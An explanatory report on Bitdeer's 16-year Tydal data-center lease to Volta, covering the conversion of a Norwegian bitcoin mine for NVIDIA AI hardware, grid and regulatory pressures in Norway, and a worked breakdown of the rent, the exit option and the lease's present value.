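# Bitdeer's 16-year Tydal data center lease to Volta and its expansion beyond bitcoin mining

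## The companies, the site and the agreement

The Tydal lease is a 16-year agreement under which Bitdeer, a Singapore company whose main business is bitcoin mining, rents data center capacity in central Norway to Volta, a young company that builds computing sites for AI developers. Bitdeer (2026) published the terms on August 4 and valued the contract at about $4.7 billion. Volta gets 121 megawatts of computing capacity, which it will use to run NVIDIA chips for a customer that Bitdeer identifies only as "a leading AI lab". Volta may extend the lease once, by eight years, which would bring the total value to about $8.0 billion. It may also leave after ten years without paying a fee. The deal drew attention because it is large relative to Bitdeer's size. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research, put the average rent at about $294 million a year, according to The Block's *Bitdeer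 stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026). That is about a third of Bitdeer's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Bitdeer's shares jumped before the market opened and lost much of the gain the same morning.

### Landlord and tenant

Jihan Wu founded Bitdeer and is its chairman and chief executive. The company began inside Bitmain, the Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining machines that Wu co-founded, and separated from it in 2021. Its shares trade on Nasdaq under the symbol BTDR. Most of Bitdeer's revenue still comes from mining bitcoin at its own and other companies' sites, which made up about 86 percent of the $320.7 million total in the third quarter of 2026, according to the breakdown in EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). Bitdeer also designs, manufactures and sells mining machines under the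 name SEALMINER, and runs a small AI cloud. On its August 10 earnings call, Bitdeer (2026) presented the Tydal lease as the start of another line of business, renting out data center space.

Bitdeer has operated in Norway since 2018. Besides Tydal, it has an 84-megawatt site at Molde, which was still mining bitcoin as of the second-quarter results (Bitdeer, 2026). The landlord in the lease is Bitdeer's Norwegian subsidiary, Tydal Data Center AS. Norwegian entrepreneurs Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni founded the company, and Bryhni remains its chairman under Bitdeer's ownership. Its campus is on the Kirkvollen industrial site in Tydal, a municipality in the Trøndelag region.

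Volta, led by co-founder and chief executive Ricard Boada, develops, finances, builds and operates large computing sites for AI companies. Its subsidiary Volta Tydal AS is the tenant.

The contract therefore binds two local subsidiaries, and a subsidiary's promise to pay rent for 16 years is only as reliable as the money behind it. This is why Bitdeer's announcement highlights about $1.3 billion in letters of credit, under which banks promise to pay the landlord if the tenant defaults and the stated conditions are met.

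### What a mine, a landlord and an AI cloud sell

A bitcoin mine earns its income from the bitcoin network rather than from customers in the usual sense. Its machines rapidly repeat one calculation, and about every ten minutes the network awards new coins and users' transaction fees to the first miner to find a valid answer. Over time, a miner's share of those awards matches its share of the network's computing power. Its income therefore depends on the price of bitcoin and the number of machines its rivals run, and no contract fixes it in advance. Miners normally own their machines. At the end of June 2026, Bitdeer was running about 243,000 of its own and had placed others in other companies' buildings, an arrangement it calls co-mining.

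In colocation, the landlord provides a building with electricity, cooling and security, and the tenant brings its own computers and decides what to run on them. If the chips are out of date in four years, the tenant bears the loss. The landlord earns rent set years ahead by contract, so its main risks are that it delivers the building late or that the tenant stops paying.

An AI cloud provider buys or leases GPUs, the processors that perform most of the computation in training and running AI models, and charges customers for time on them. The provider can charge far more per megawatt than a landlord because it sells ready-to-use computing, but it has to pay for the chips and bears the cost when they are idle. Bitdeer's own AI cloud had 4,248 GPUs at the end of June, about 95 percent of them in use.

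Bitdeer is the landlord at Tydal. Volta leases the space and deploys the GPUs, with Dell Technologies as technology provider, and the AI lab buys the computing from Volta. Haris Basit, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, said on the August call that Bitdeer had judged Volta partly on its technical ability to deploy GPUs at this scale. Bitdeer does not need that ability itself for this contract, and it receives no share of the lab's payments beyond the rent. In Malaysia, Bitdeer is the tenant. It signed a ten-year lease there for 21.7 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and will install NVIDIA systems for its AI cloud.

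### Two kinds of megawatt

Electricity is the scarce input in all of these businesses, so the industry measures a site by the power it can draw. The announcements about Tydal use two measures. IT megawatts measure the power available to the computers, while gross megawatts measure the site's total capacity, including power used for cooling and lost in transformers and cables. Volta is renting 121 IT megawatts, which Bitdeer estimates will require 133 gross megawatts.

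Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. For Volta's halls it is 133 / 121, or about 1.1, which means the site uses roughly one extra watt for every ten that reach the computers. Bitdeer charges rent by the IT megawatt, so a higher PUE would leave it with less to rent out. At a PUE of 1.5, the same 133 gross megawatts would leave only about 89 for computers, over a quarter less. The 1.1 figure is a design value, and nobody can measure the real ratio until the halls are running under load.

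The distinction also explains why Bitdeer described Tydal as a 180-megawatt project in March 2026 but announced a 121-megawatt lease in August. The 180 megawatts is a gross figure for the whole campus. Volta's four data halls account for 133 megawatts of it, and the other 47 belong to two halls that Bitdeer is developing for later use, either for another tenant or for its own AI cloud.

### From purchase to lease

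Bitdeer entered Tydal through an acquisition. In April 2024, it agreed to buy Tydal Data Center and Troll Housing, a server-housing company, from Renol Invest and Bryhni.com, according to MergerLinks (2024), a database of company deals. The parties did not disclose the price.

Bitdeer then expanded the campus as a bitcoin mine. In its update for September 2025, Bitdeer (2025) reported that it had finished connecting the site to power. A month later, it had completed 175 megawatts of water-cooled mining capacity there and was already doing detailed planning and design to convert the site for AI, as TipRanks relayed.

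On March 30, 2026, Bitdeer (2026) announced that its subsidiary had hired Data Center Installations AS, a Norwegian specialist contractor, to convert the site. The plan followed an NVIDIA reference design and was primarily for colocation of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Bitdeer had therefore decided what sort of tenant it wanted and hired a builder three months before it signed a lease. This carried some risk, but it also meant Bitdeer could offer the site to a customer that needed space soon. Basit later explained that Volta's ability to move quickly had counted in its favour because the site was only months from opening. By the May production update, Bitdeer (2026) was calling colocation leases management's top priority and reported that negotiations over Tydal had reached an advanced stage.

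In March Bitdeer expected all 180 gross megawatts of the campus as early as December 2026. Under the August schedule, only 66.5 gross megawatts, a little over a third of the campus and half of Volta's capacity, are due to start that month, on December 31. The other half of Volta's capacity is due to start on March 31, 2027, and the two remaining halls in the second half of 2027.

On June 29 Bitdeer (2026) announced that Tydal Data Center AS had signed a colocation lease. It did not name the tenant or give the capacity, price or duration. It warned that the lease would not take effect until certain conditions outside its control were met, including arrangements that the tenant still had to complete with its own customer and suppliers, and it gave no assurance that they would be. Bitdeer promised to publish the commercial terms once the lease took effect, which it expected within a month. The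 trade press accepted the warning, and TheEnergyMag called the lease conditional in its headline, *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site*.

The terms followed on August 4, 36 days after the signing.

### Whether the lease is in force

Lawyers call requirements like those of June "conditions precedent". The main obligations of a signed contract do not begin until such conditions are met. Bitdeer has been less explicit about whether Volta met them than its June announcement led readers to expect. In the August 4 release, the company again wrote that it had "executed" the lease, but it had used the same word in June, when the lease was not yet effective, so the word does not show that the conditions were met. The release contains no effective date and no statement that the conditions no longer applied. On the August 10 call, Michael Potter, the chief financial officer,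 told investors that the lease "has now been executed", but neither he nor Basit gave an effective date in their prepared remarks.

Circumstantial evidence still suggests that the lease is in force. Bitdeer had tied publication of the terms to the lease taking effect, and it published them a few days later than planned. The August release omits the warning, made five weeks earlier in June, that the lease might never take effect, though it still lists many other risks. According to the release, Volta now had an end customer for the whole capacity and Dell as a technology provider, the kind of arrangements that had been outstanding in June.

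Later descriptions are consistent with this. Lowenstein Sandler, one of Bitdeer's law firms on the deal, presents the lease as completed work and mentions no conditions. In late August, TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Nears 9% of Bitcoin Block Rewards After Sixfold Share Gain* (2026) described Bitdeer as developing the site under the agreement. In the company's July update, carried by Webull, Potter counted the lease as a step towards "contracted, long-term revenue". These descriptions all come from Bitdeer, its advisers or reporters working from its announcements, so they show how the company regards the lease but add little independent confirmation. The lease most likely took effect on or shortly before August 4, but that is an inference from Bitdeer's conduct, because the announcement in which Bitdeer had led investors to expect the date does not give it.

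In June, it was uncertain whether the lease would take effect at all. It has since taken effect, but Bitdeer can terminate it if Volta misses certain milestones in arranging letters of credit. The banks had not yet issued the letters on August 4, though Bitdeer wrote that it "anticipated" them, subject to customary conditions.

Bitdeer had apparently not made that choice by November 10, when it reported third-quarter results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) still listed the Tydal lease among the highlights, at the same $4.7 billion and 121 IT megawatts. The first halls were due to open seven weeks later.

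## Turning a bitcoin mine into an AI data center

The Tydal mine had a large connection to the power grid, which AI developers find hard to get. A developer building on an empty site would have had to join a queue for a connection of that size. Mines and AI data centers both turn electricity into computation and heat, so the equipment that delivers their power is much the same. A high-voltage line runs to a substation, transformers step the voltage down, and cables carry the power to the halls. According to Baxtel's directory entry *BitDeer*, the Tydal site has its own substation and used immersion cooling, in which machines sit in tanks of a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026) noted that the site has operated since 2021. By the autumn of 2025, it had 175 megawatts of mining capacity.

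Much less carries over inside the halls. A mining machine is a metal box slightly larger than a shoebox, and a large mine holds tens of thousands of them. Each works alone, so a breakdown costs the owner only that machine's share of the income. The machines exchange only short messages with the outside world, so a modest internet connection is enough for the whole site. In the summer of 2026, Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, told the regional newspaper Adresseavisen that the company had thrown out the mining computers and begun rebuilding, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026).

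### What the new racks need

Bitdeer designed the halls for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 GPUs work together as one machine. A cabinet's power draw depends on how its operator configures it, so the number of cabinets is an estimate. If each draws 200 kilowatts, Volta's 121 IT megawatts would supply 605 cabinets holding about 43,600 GPUs. At 230 kilowatts each, it would supply 526 cabinets holding about 37,900 GPUs. The actual count is probably somewhat lower at any given power draw, because network switches and storage also use part of the 121 megawatts.

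A 200-kilowatt cabinet gives off as much heat as a hundred household fan heaters. Air cooling cannot remove that much heat, so coolant has to flow through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The mine's immersion tanks do not fit such cabinets. The halls need new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and the pumps need their own backup power because chips this dense overheat soon after the coolant stops moving. Tydal's design includes two water supplies so that cooling continues if one fails.

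Network connections have to grow as well. Bryhni told Digi.no that the company had leased dark fiber in many directions. Dark fiber is optical cable already in the ground that the lessee connects to its own equipment. Several Norwegian fiber suppliers are also present at the site.

The largest electrical change is redundancy, spare equipment that takes over when something fails. A miner can accept a single path from the substation to the machines and lose some income during repairs, but a tenant with a row of NVL72 cabinets expects the power to stay on. Bitdeer describes the campus as having "dual grid connectivity", so a fault on one incoming connection need not cut power to the site. Within the site, the design follows a scheme called 4N/3.

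N stands for the capacity needed to carry the full load. In a 4N/3 scheme, four power systems share that load, and each is big enough to carry a third of it. A hall that needs 30 megawatts, roughly the average for Volta's four, would have four 10-megawatt systems, each normally carrying 7.5 megawatts. If one fails or shuts down for maintenance, the other three each carry 10 megawatts and the computers keep running.

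The hall then has 40 megawatts of equipment for a 30-megawatt load. Complete duplication, which engineers call 2N, would take 60. But if a second system failed while the first was being repaired, only 20 megawatts would remain, and a third of the hall would have to shut down. Operators also have to keep each system at or below three quarters of its capacity in normal use, so that the other three can take over its load if it fails.

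### Why a mine can switch off

Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to interrupt. Each guess at a valid answer is independent of the last, so a machine that stops for an hour loses only that hour's expected income, and nobody is waiting for the result. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners are better off switching their machines off when a megawatt-hour costs more than the bitcoin it can earn. A grid operator that is short of power can also pay them to stop before prices reach that point.

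AI computing is harder to interrupt. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs that must stay synchronized, and if some go offline, the others usually stop too. Engineers save the state of the run at intervals so they can restart from the last save, but any work done since then is lost. At a site that answers users' requests, an outage cuts off customers immediately. Bryhni told Digi.no that the American lab will supply AI services to Europe from Tydal, which suggests that at least part of the site will handle such requests.

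The cost of the equipment matters even more than the lost work. *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers, estimates a capital cost of $3.5 billion for a site with 92 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 million per megawatt. Spread over an assumed five years, that is roughly $870 an hour for each megawatt, whether or not the computers are running. At the Narvik electricity price of 4 to 5 cents, if that is per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of power costs $40 to $50 an hour. The price of electricity would have to rise nearly twentyfold before switching off saved as much as the idle equipment costs.

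Bryhni's answer to this problem is a "breathing data center", which draws less power from the grid when it is strained while keeping its computers running. *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt* (Viseth, 2026) reported that the site is to have the largest battery in the Nordic countries, able to supply the campus's full 180 megawatts. The data center could switch to the battery when the grid is under pressure.

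A battery's megawatt rating is the most power it can deliver at once. How long it can deliver that power depends on the megawatt-hours it stores, a figure that Viseth did not give. With 180 megawatt-hours, it would run the full campus for one hour. That would help on a cold evening when demand peaks, but it would do little in a dry year, when a country that relies on hydropower can be short of water for months. A mine can stay off for months if its owner accepts the loss, so the conversion removes some flexibility from the Norwegian power system even with the battery.

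The site will also have a high-voltage capacitor bank to smooth the GPUs' uneven power draw, Viseth reported. During a training run, thousands of GPUs tend to calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall within seconds. Mining machines draw nearly constant power, so the old site had much less need for such equipment.

### The construction schedule

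Data Center Installations (DCI), the contractor for the conversion, belongs to Sparc Group, a Swedish company that buys installation firms and has more than 1,000 employees. When Bitdeer (2026) announced the contract in March, DCI's co-founder Bjørn Arve Olsen called it "a significant milestone" for the firm, both financially and operationally. This suggests that the job is large by DCI's standards, although contractors tend to say such things about new contracts.

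The lease has two phases of 60.5 IT megawatts each, and the first is due on December 31. In the latest account of progress, on November 20, Viseth described many hundreds of workers on the site and a very tight timetable. Operations were still due to start at New Year.

Six weeks before the target date, the schedule had not changed, though that assurance came from the chairman of the company that has to meet it. After construction, and before the computers go into regular use, engineers normally run the halls on an artificial load, cut the power on purpose and check that the backup systems take over. A fault at that stage can mean reopening finished work. Hundreds of people were still building in late November, so a delay of some weeks to the first phase would not be surprising, but Viseth's account contained no sign of one.

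### The November halt

The most serious threat to the schedule came on Monday, November 9, when Statnett, the state-owned operator of Norway's transmission grid, stopped granting new power reservations to data centers. Viseth reported that a full stop could have put Tydal in breach of contract and brought large costs. After some hectic hours, it became clear that the site could start as planned.

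Statnett is concerned about how data centers behave on the grid, as well as how much power they use. Peer Olav Østli, its head of system operation, said that their technical characteristics are very important for a stable power system, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Software controls their load, which can change quickly and by a large amount. They are also sensitive to disturbances. If a brief voltage dip makes several large sites switch to their batteries at once, the grid suddenly loses hundreds of megawatts of demand, and the surplus generation can turn a small fault into a larger one.

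Statnett plans to write new technical requirements during the pause, which it expects to end by August 1, 2027. These may cover when a data center is allowed to disconnect during a disturbance and how quickly its consumption is allowed to change. The energy regulator RME has to approve the requirements.

The halt does not affect existing connections, and sites whose technical specifications Statnett has already approved may still connect. Tydal had operated for years but was still at risk, probably because the halt covers applications for technical approval. The site's computers, batteries and power systems were new, and an AI load behaves differently from that of a mine. Neither Statnett nor Bryhni has explicitly given this explanation.

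The freeze hit other developers harder. Sævold (2026) reported in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* that a project's stage would decide whether it had to wait, even if it already held a reservation. Bryhni told her that eight months was "an eternity" in the AI industry. A few days later, Sævold (2026) counted 24 reservations with connection dates before August 1 in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* and found that only six could go ahead as normal. Tydal appears to be one of the six, since Viseth cited that list when she reported that the site could start.

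### The 47 megawatts outside the lease

In its August announcement, Bitdeer said only that the two halls Volta is not renting were for "future AI / HPC use cases" (HPC is high-performance computing). Digi.no reported the same day that Bitdeer will use the halls' 47 megawatts for its own AI cloud, which will sell computing to customers.

That would greatly expand Bitdeer's cloud business. If the two halls are as efficient as Volta's, about 43 of their 47 gross megawatts would be available for computers. They could then hold around 15,400 GPUs in Rubin cabinets drawing 200 kilowatts each, more than three times the number Bitdeer's AI cloud had at the end of June. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for Narvik, building and equipping the halls would cost about $1.6 billion. A tenant would bring its own chips and spare Bitdeer most of that expense, so leasing the halls out remains a realistic alternative.

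The reserve is also more exposed to regulation than Volta's halls. It is due to open in the second half of 2027, around or after the end of Statnett's pause, when the new technical requirements should be in force. It is unclear whether the November clearance covers all 180 megawatts or only the phases about to open. Bryhni expects the site to meet many, though not necessarily all, of the conditions in the government's planned licensing scheme, because it followed Statnett's latest technical requirements.

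Part of the reserve already has a use. Bryhni has set aside a quarter of the campus for the company's own projects, a share that matches the 47 megawatts. In the summer he gave one million GPU-hours to his employer, the research center SimulaMet, and to NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim. He plans to give away another million and has public authorities and start-ups in mind. Researchers now rely on a machine called Olivia, whose 448 NVIDIA GPUs would take three months to deliver a million GPU-hours. With the GPU count estimated above, the two reserve halls could do so in under three days.

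### Norwegian power and politics

Viseth's headline translates as "If you are an electron, Tydal is very central". The village is in the mountains about 25 kilometers from the Swedish border, far from any large city but close to hydropower and transmission lines. It is in NO3, the central zone of Norway's five electricity price zones, where power has usually been cheaper than in the south. The price matters mainly to Volta, which reimburses Bitdeer for electricity.

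Volta's halls would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year at full load. Bryhni told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that the whole campus's 180 megawatts equal about half the electricity use of Trondheim, Norway's third-largest city. That is less than 1 percent of Norway's peak demand, which is a little over 25,000 megawatts. The difficulty for the grid is the number of similar projects. According to Statnett figures reported by Evertiq, Norway has 800 megawatts of data centers connected, 4,200 with reserved capacity and 9,100 in the queue, with inquiries for a further 18,000. Many of the queued projects will never be built, but those already connected or holding reservations would equal a fifth of peak demand.

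Norwegian officials used to be more enthusiastic about data centers. *The data centre industry*, a strategy from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, called the sector "a sustainable industry of the future". Bitcoin mining never had that standing, and in June 2025 the government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive technology. Tydal moved from mining, the part of the industry politicians liked least, to AI shortly before they began to have doubts about other data centers too.

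The doubts grew over the summer and autumn of 2026. In July Kjetil Lund, head of the energy directorate NVE, admitted that the growth of data centers was "more extensive than we envisaged" (Sævold, 2026, *Datasenterbransjen spiser stadig mer av kraftoverskuddet*). New figures in September suggested a far larger power deficit than the previous year's estimate (Håbrekke, 2026, *Datasentrene kan gi et stort strømunderskudd*). The same month Finholt (2026), a software developer, calculated in *Norge setter av 10 ganger mer kraft til datasentre enn vi trenger* that Norway was setting aside ten times the power it would need if the whole country used AI, and asked what Norway would get in return. By late October several parties in parliament wanted to stop data center construction, but they lacked a majority (Sævold, 2026, *Økt støtte til datasenter-frys på Stortinget*).

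On the day of Statnett's halt, the government announced that it would require data centers to be licensed so that it could decide which to favor. Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalization minister, told Bloomberg that Norway wants data centers but "cannot have all types". The government has said that digital security, emergency preparedness and access to AI computing would count in a project's favor.

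Industry groups objected. Reynir Johannesson, who leads the data center association NDI, complained that the government was using the grid queue as its reason without doing anything to shorten it, according to Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026). He pointed out that Poland had cut its own queue by 90 percent within months by making applicants put money down. Øystein Eriksen Søreide of Abelia, an employers' association for technology companies, objected most to retroactive rules. Conditions imposed on working data centers are a bigger risk to Bitdeer, which has promised capacity at Tydal for 16 years, than a limit on new ones. Such a limit would make its existing halls scarcer and probably more valuable.

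Finholt's question about what Norway gets is awkward because a Singapore company owns the site and an American lab will use it. Bryhni replies that the lab will also have many Norwegian customers. He has said that Norway's wealth tax forced him to sell in 2024, because the tax on his share of the data center had grown to many times his professor's salary, and that it would have been wise for the country if he had kept his share. But foreign ownership is normal in the industry. A Norwegian report cited by Bloomberg put foreign ownership at about 90 percent of data center capacity and found that data centers create relatively few jobs once they are running.

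### Jobs and heat in a village of 770

Even a number of jobs that is small by national standards can be large for Tydal, which has 770 inhabitants. Tydal Data Center had about 50 employees in August 2026 and expected around 100 jobs at the site as it grows, which Bryhni said includes experts from its customers. The municipality told SVT that it expects more than 100 permanent jobs, plus service work. One hundred jobs would equal 13 percent of the population, although some of the workers may live elsewhere or come for short stays. The company was building 15 homes for newcomers and had finished nine by August.

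Evertiq, citing SVT, reported that the municipality sees only advantages in the project. Jens Arne Kvello, a local Centre Party politician, said that a rural municipality usually has to offer support to attract a business, but that here it was the other way round. The return looks smaller relative to the electricity used, because a hundred jobs on 180 megawatts is a little over one job for every two megawatts. This is the ratio that matters to a government choosing between uses for scarce power.

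Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. Volta's halls would give off about 1,500 megawatt-hours a year for each resident of Tydal, far more than the village could use to warm its buildings. In March Bitdeer wrote of plans to use the heat for food production on the neighboring property. Although the state does not require heat reuse, Bitdeer has since built a road to a municipal plot nearby and laid district heating pipes, fiber and conduits for power.

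Nobody had publicly signed up to use the pipes by late November. Bryhni told Viseth about greenhouses that could grow tomatoes, cucumbers and perhaps mangoes. He said growers now burn propane for both warmth and carbon dioxide, and have to find an alternative because a ban takes effect in 2031. He also suggested turning wood chips into charcoal and farming Arctic char on land, using the fish waste to feed the plants. The pipes make these projects more likely than a promise alone would. But free heat covers only one of a greenhouse's costs, and the greenhouse would still need an investor, staff and a way to get vegetables to market from a mountain village.

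### Whether Tydal will be Norway's largest

In March, Bitdeer expected Tydal to be "Norway's largest operational AI data center" when completed, and one of the largest in Europe. Its English announcement on August 4 called the site only "among Norway's largest". Digi.no reported that Bitdeer's Norwegian subsidiary kept the stronger wording in a press release the same day. By November, Viseth was calling the site Europe's largest AI data center.

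The main rival project is in Narvik, in the far north. OpenAI agreed in July 2025 to be an anchor customer there, and the project was called Stargate Norway. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025), the first goal was 230 megawatts, with plans for another 290. w.media's *Bitdeer to develop 180 MW AI data center in Norway* (2026) described it as the only other Norwegian project on such a scale and said it aimed to have 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs by the end of 2026. The site is now called Nscale Narvik, after its developer, and Epoch AI thinks Microsoft is the likely user. UiT The Arctic University of Norway's *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative* called it, too, Europe's largest when a minister laid the foundation stone in November 2025.

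Narvik is the larger project overall, with 230 megawatts reserved on the grid against Tydal's 180. Which is the larger operational site depends on the date. Epoch AI projected in August that Narvik would have 92 megawatts of IT power in the fourth quarter of 2026. If both projects keep to their figures, Tydal will be the smaller of the two when it opens on December 31 with 60.5 megawatts. It would reach 121 megawatts at the end of March 2027 and could then take the lead, provided Narvik had not grown past that level. Sævold still described Narvik as under construction in mid-November, so a delay there could put Tydal ahead sooner.

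## How the rent adds up and what the 90 percent margin leaves out

Once the halls at Tydal open, Volta will pay an average of about $202 a month over 16 years for each of the 121,000 kilowatts available to its computers. Bitdeer calculates that average on contracted capacity, so the rent shouldn't depend on how heavily Volta uses its chips. This rate and a yearly increase of 3 percent are enough to calculate almost every large number in the August announcement, but the 90 percent margin also depends on Bitdeer's own estimate of the site's operating costs.

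### Who pays for what

Bitdeer calls the Tydal contract a modified gross lease, which falls between a gross lease and a net lease. In a gross lease, the tenant pays one sum and the landlord covers the building's running costs out of it. In a net lease, the tenant pays some or all of those costs on top of the rent. At Tydal, Volta reimburses the full cost of electricity, while Bitdeer pays the property's other direct operating costs, along with property tax and insurance.

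Volta pays base rent for the space plus a service fee. Bitdeer has not published how the payment is split between the two or what the services are. In most colocation buildings, such services include maintenance, security and the staff who run the power and cooling equipment. Both the rent and the fee rise by 3 percent a year, so the total does too.

Without the reimbursement, electricity would probably be Bitdeer's largest running cost at the site. Bitdeer paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour across its operations in the second quarter of 2026. At that price, which may differ from the price at Tydal, running Volta's halls at full load would cost about $51 million a year, more than a fifth of the first year's rent. If the price doubled, Volta would pay another $51 million a year and Bitdeer's income from the lease would not change. Haris Basit told analysts on the August call that this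 "protects our margin from energy price volatility".

Bitdeer still has some exposure to electricity costs, even with the pass-through in place. If it pays the supplier before billing Volta and Volta stops paying, Volta would owe it roughly $4 million for power for each month of full use, on top of rent. Bitdeer also has power purchase arrangements in Norway that it treats as derivatives, so it revalues them as market prices move. They produced a $13.0 million gain in the second quarter but could produce a loss if prices moved the other way. Bitdeer has not said whether these arrangements supply Tydal or its mine at Molde, or whether Volta would share in a gain or loss.

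Full reimbursement also weakens Bitdeer's reason to save power. If the halls ran at a PUE of 1.2 instead of the planned 1.1, they would draw about 12 more megawatts for the same computing, which would cost nearly $5 million a year. Volta would pay for it, unless the contract sets a PUE limit and makes Bitdeer cover the cost of exceeding it. Such limits are common in the industry, but Bitdeer has not announced one for Tydal.

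Bitdeer bears the inflation risk because the rent rises by a fixed 3 percent a year. The rent in year 16 will buy about 16 percent more than the rent in year one if prices rise by 2 percent a year, but a quarter less if they rise by 5 percent. The effect on the margin is much smaller. A 90 percent margin implies running costs of about $23 million in the first year. Even if those costs grew by 6 percent a year, twice as fast as the rent, the margin in year 16 would still be about 85 percent.

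The currency risk depends on whether Volta pays its rent in dollars or kroner, which Bitdeer has not specified. Bitdeer gives every figure in dollars, which suggests that the rent is in dollars too, while staff, local contractors and property tax in Norway are paid in kroner. If the krone rose by a fifth against the dollar, the $23 million of running costs could grow by almost $5 million, and the margin would fall to a tolerable 88 percent or so. If the rent is in kroner, the risk is much larger, because the dollar value of all the income would move with the exchange rate.

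Bitdeer's most immediate risk is late delivery. Basit said that both phases have to be fully ready for the customer's GPUs on their start dates. At the first-year rate, each phase earns $9.7 million a month, so a three-month delay to one of them would reduce Bitdeer's 2027 income by $29 million. Bitdeer would get that money back later if the 16 years run from the actual start, but not if they end on a fixed date. Bitdeer has not published any penalties for delay, but Viseth reported that a full grid stop in November could have meant a breach of contract and large costs, which suggests that the lease contains some.

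### From $160 to $4.7 billion

Bitdeer published the average rate but not the opening one, which has to be lower because the rent rises every year. If the first year's rent is 1, the second year's is 1.03, the third's is 1.03 × 1.03, and so on. The total for 16 years is

(1.03^16 − 1) / 0.03 = 20.16

or 1.26 a year on average. Dividing $202 by 1.26 gives an opening rate of about $160 per kilowatt per month. The first full year's rent is then

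$160 × 121,000 kilowatts × 12 months = $232 million

and 20.16 times that sum is $4.68 billion, which Bitdeer rounds to $4.7 billion. The table carries the same calculation through the eight-year renewal. It treats all four halls as opening on the same day.

| Lease years | Monthly rate per kilowatt, first to last year | Rent and service fees in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $160 to $209 | $2.66 billion | $2.66 billion |
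| 11 to 16 | $215 to $249 | $2.02 billion | $4.68 billion |
| 17 to 24, if Volta renews | $257 to $316 | $3.32 billion | $8.00 billion |

The result for 24 years matches Bitdeer's figure of about $8.0 billion. The company has not said explicitly how it would set the rent after a renewal, but the match implies that the rent would keep rising by 3 percent a year rather than reset to the market rate.

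The announcement also gives average revenue of $2.4 million a year per IT megawatt, which is the $202 monthly rate per kilowatt converted to years and megawatts. Mark Palmer's estimates at Benchmark, reported by The Block, are based on the same announcement. He estimates average annual revenue of $294 million, which is $4.7 billion divided by 16, and average annual net operating income of $264 million, which is 90 percent of that revenue. These estimates help investors picture the lease, but they do not independently test Bitdeer's projections.

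An average year is also a poor guide to the first years. The rent does not pass $202 until year nine, and Bitdeer will collect 56 percent of the money in the second half of the term. In 2027 the second phase will bring in rent for only nine months, so even if Bitdeer meets both deadlines, it will collect about $203 million, 31 percent less than the $294 million average.

### The right to leave after ten years

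If both phases start on time, Volta will be able to leave without a fee around the end of 2036. Palmer put the committed part of the contract at about $2.7 billion, which matches the first row of the table. The other $2.0 billion of the headline figure depends on whether Volta stays, which it does not have to decide for another decade. Because the rent keeps rising, the last six years make up 43 percent of the contract's value but only 37.5 percent of its length.

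Volta's choice will depend largely on what similar space costs by then. Suppose $160 is the market rate today and market rents rise 2 percent a year. In year 11 the market rate would be $195, while Volta would owe Bitdeer $215. Volta could move to a cheaper building or, more easily, threaten to leave and ask for a lower rent. The exit right could therefore cost Bitdeer money even if Volta stayed. If market rents rose 4 percent a year instead, similar space would cost $237. Volta would keep its $215 rate, and Bitdeer would miss out on the difference.

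If Volta moved out, it would need another site with a large power connection, and its customer would need computing during the move. But its first GPUs will be old by then, and it may already have replaced them at least once. A tenant about to buy new machines anyway can install them in another building more easily than it can move running machines. Bitdeer would keep the campus and the grid connection, which might well be worth more than the halls. It would also have ten-year-old cooling and power systems designed for NVIDIA's 2026 cabinets, and might have to spend heavily before the next tenant could use them.

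The renewal option favors Volta in the same way. In year 17 the contract rate would be $257. If market rents grew 2 percent a year from $160, similar space would cost about $220, and Volta would have little reason to renew on the agreed terms. If they grew 4 percent a year, it would cost about $300, and Volta would save money by renewing. Bitdeer is thus less likely to receive the full $8.0 billion if good tenants are hard to find than if it could charge another tenant more.

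The better measure of what Volta has promised is $2.7 billion, but that doesn't make the terms unreasonable. A tenant that commits to billions of dollars in rent in a fast-changing industry will want a way out, and ten years is long compared with the five-year contracts that Jihan Wu described as the focus of Bitdeer's own AI cloud.

### What distant rent is worth today

A dollar of rent in 2042 is worth less than a dollar in 2027, because Bitdeer could invest the earlier dollar or use it to repay debt, and the later one is less likely to be paid. Investors allow for this by discounting, which reduces each future payment by a fixed percentage for every year until it is due. At 10 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents now, and a dollar due in 16 years is worth 22 cents. The rent for year 16 would be $362 million, the largest of the base term, but it would be worth only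 $79 million at the start of the lease.

Choosing the rate takes judgment. Bitdeer's second-quarter interest expense equals about 7 percent a year on its borrowings, and shareholders usually expect more because they are paid after lenders. A rate of 10 percent is therefore a reasonable middle value for rent from a young tenant, though strong bank guarantees would justify a lower one. The next table shows the rent's value at the start of the lease, assuming each year's rent arrives at the end of the year.

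| Rent received | Sum of payments | Value at 7 percent | Value at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Full 16 years | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 24 years with renewal | $8.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

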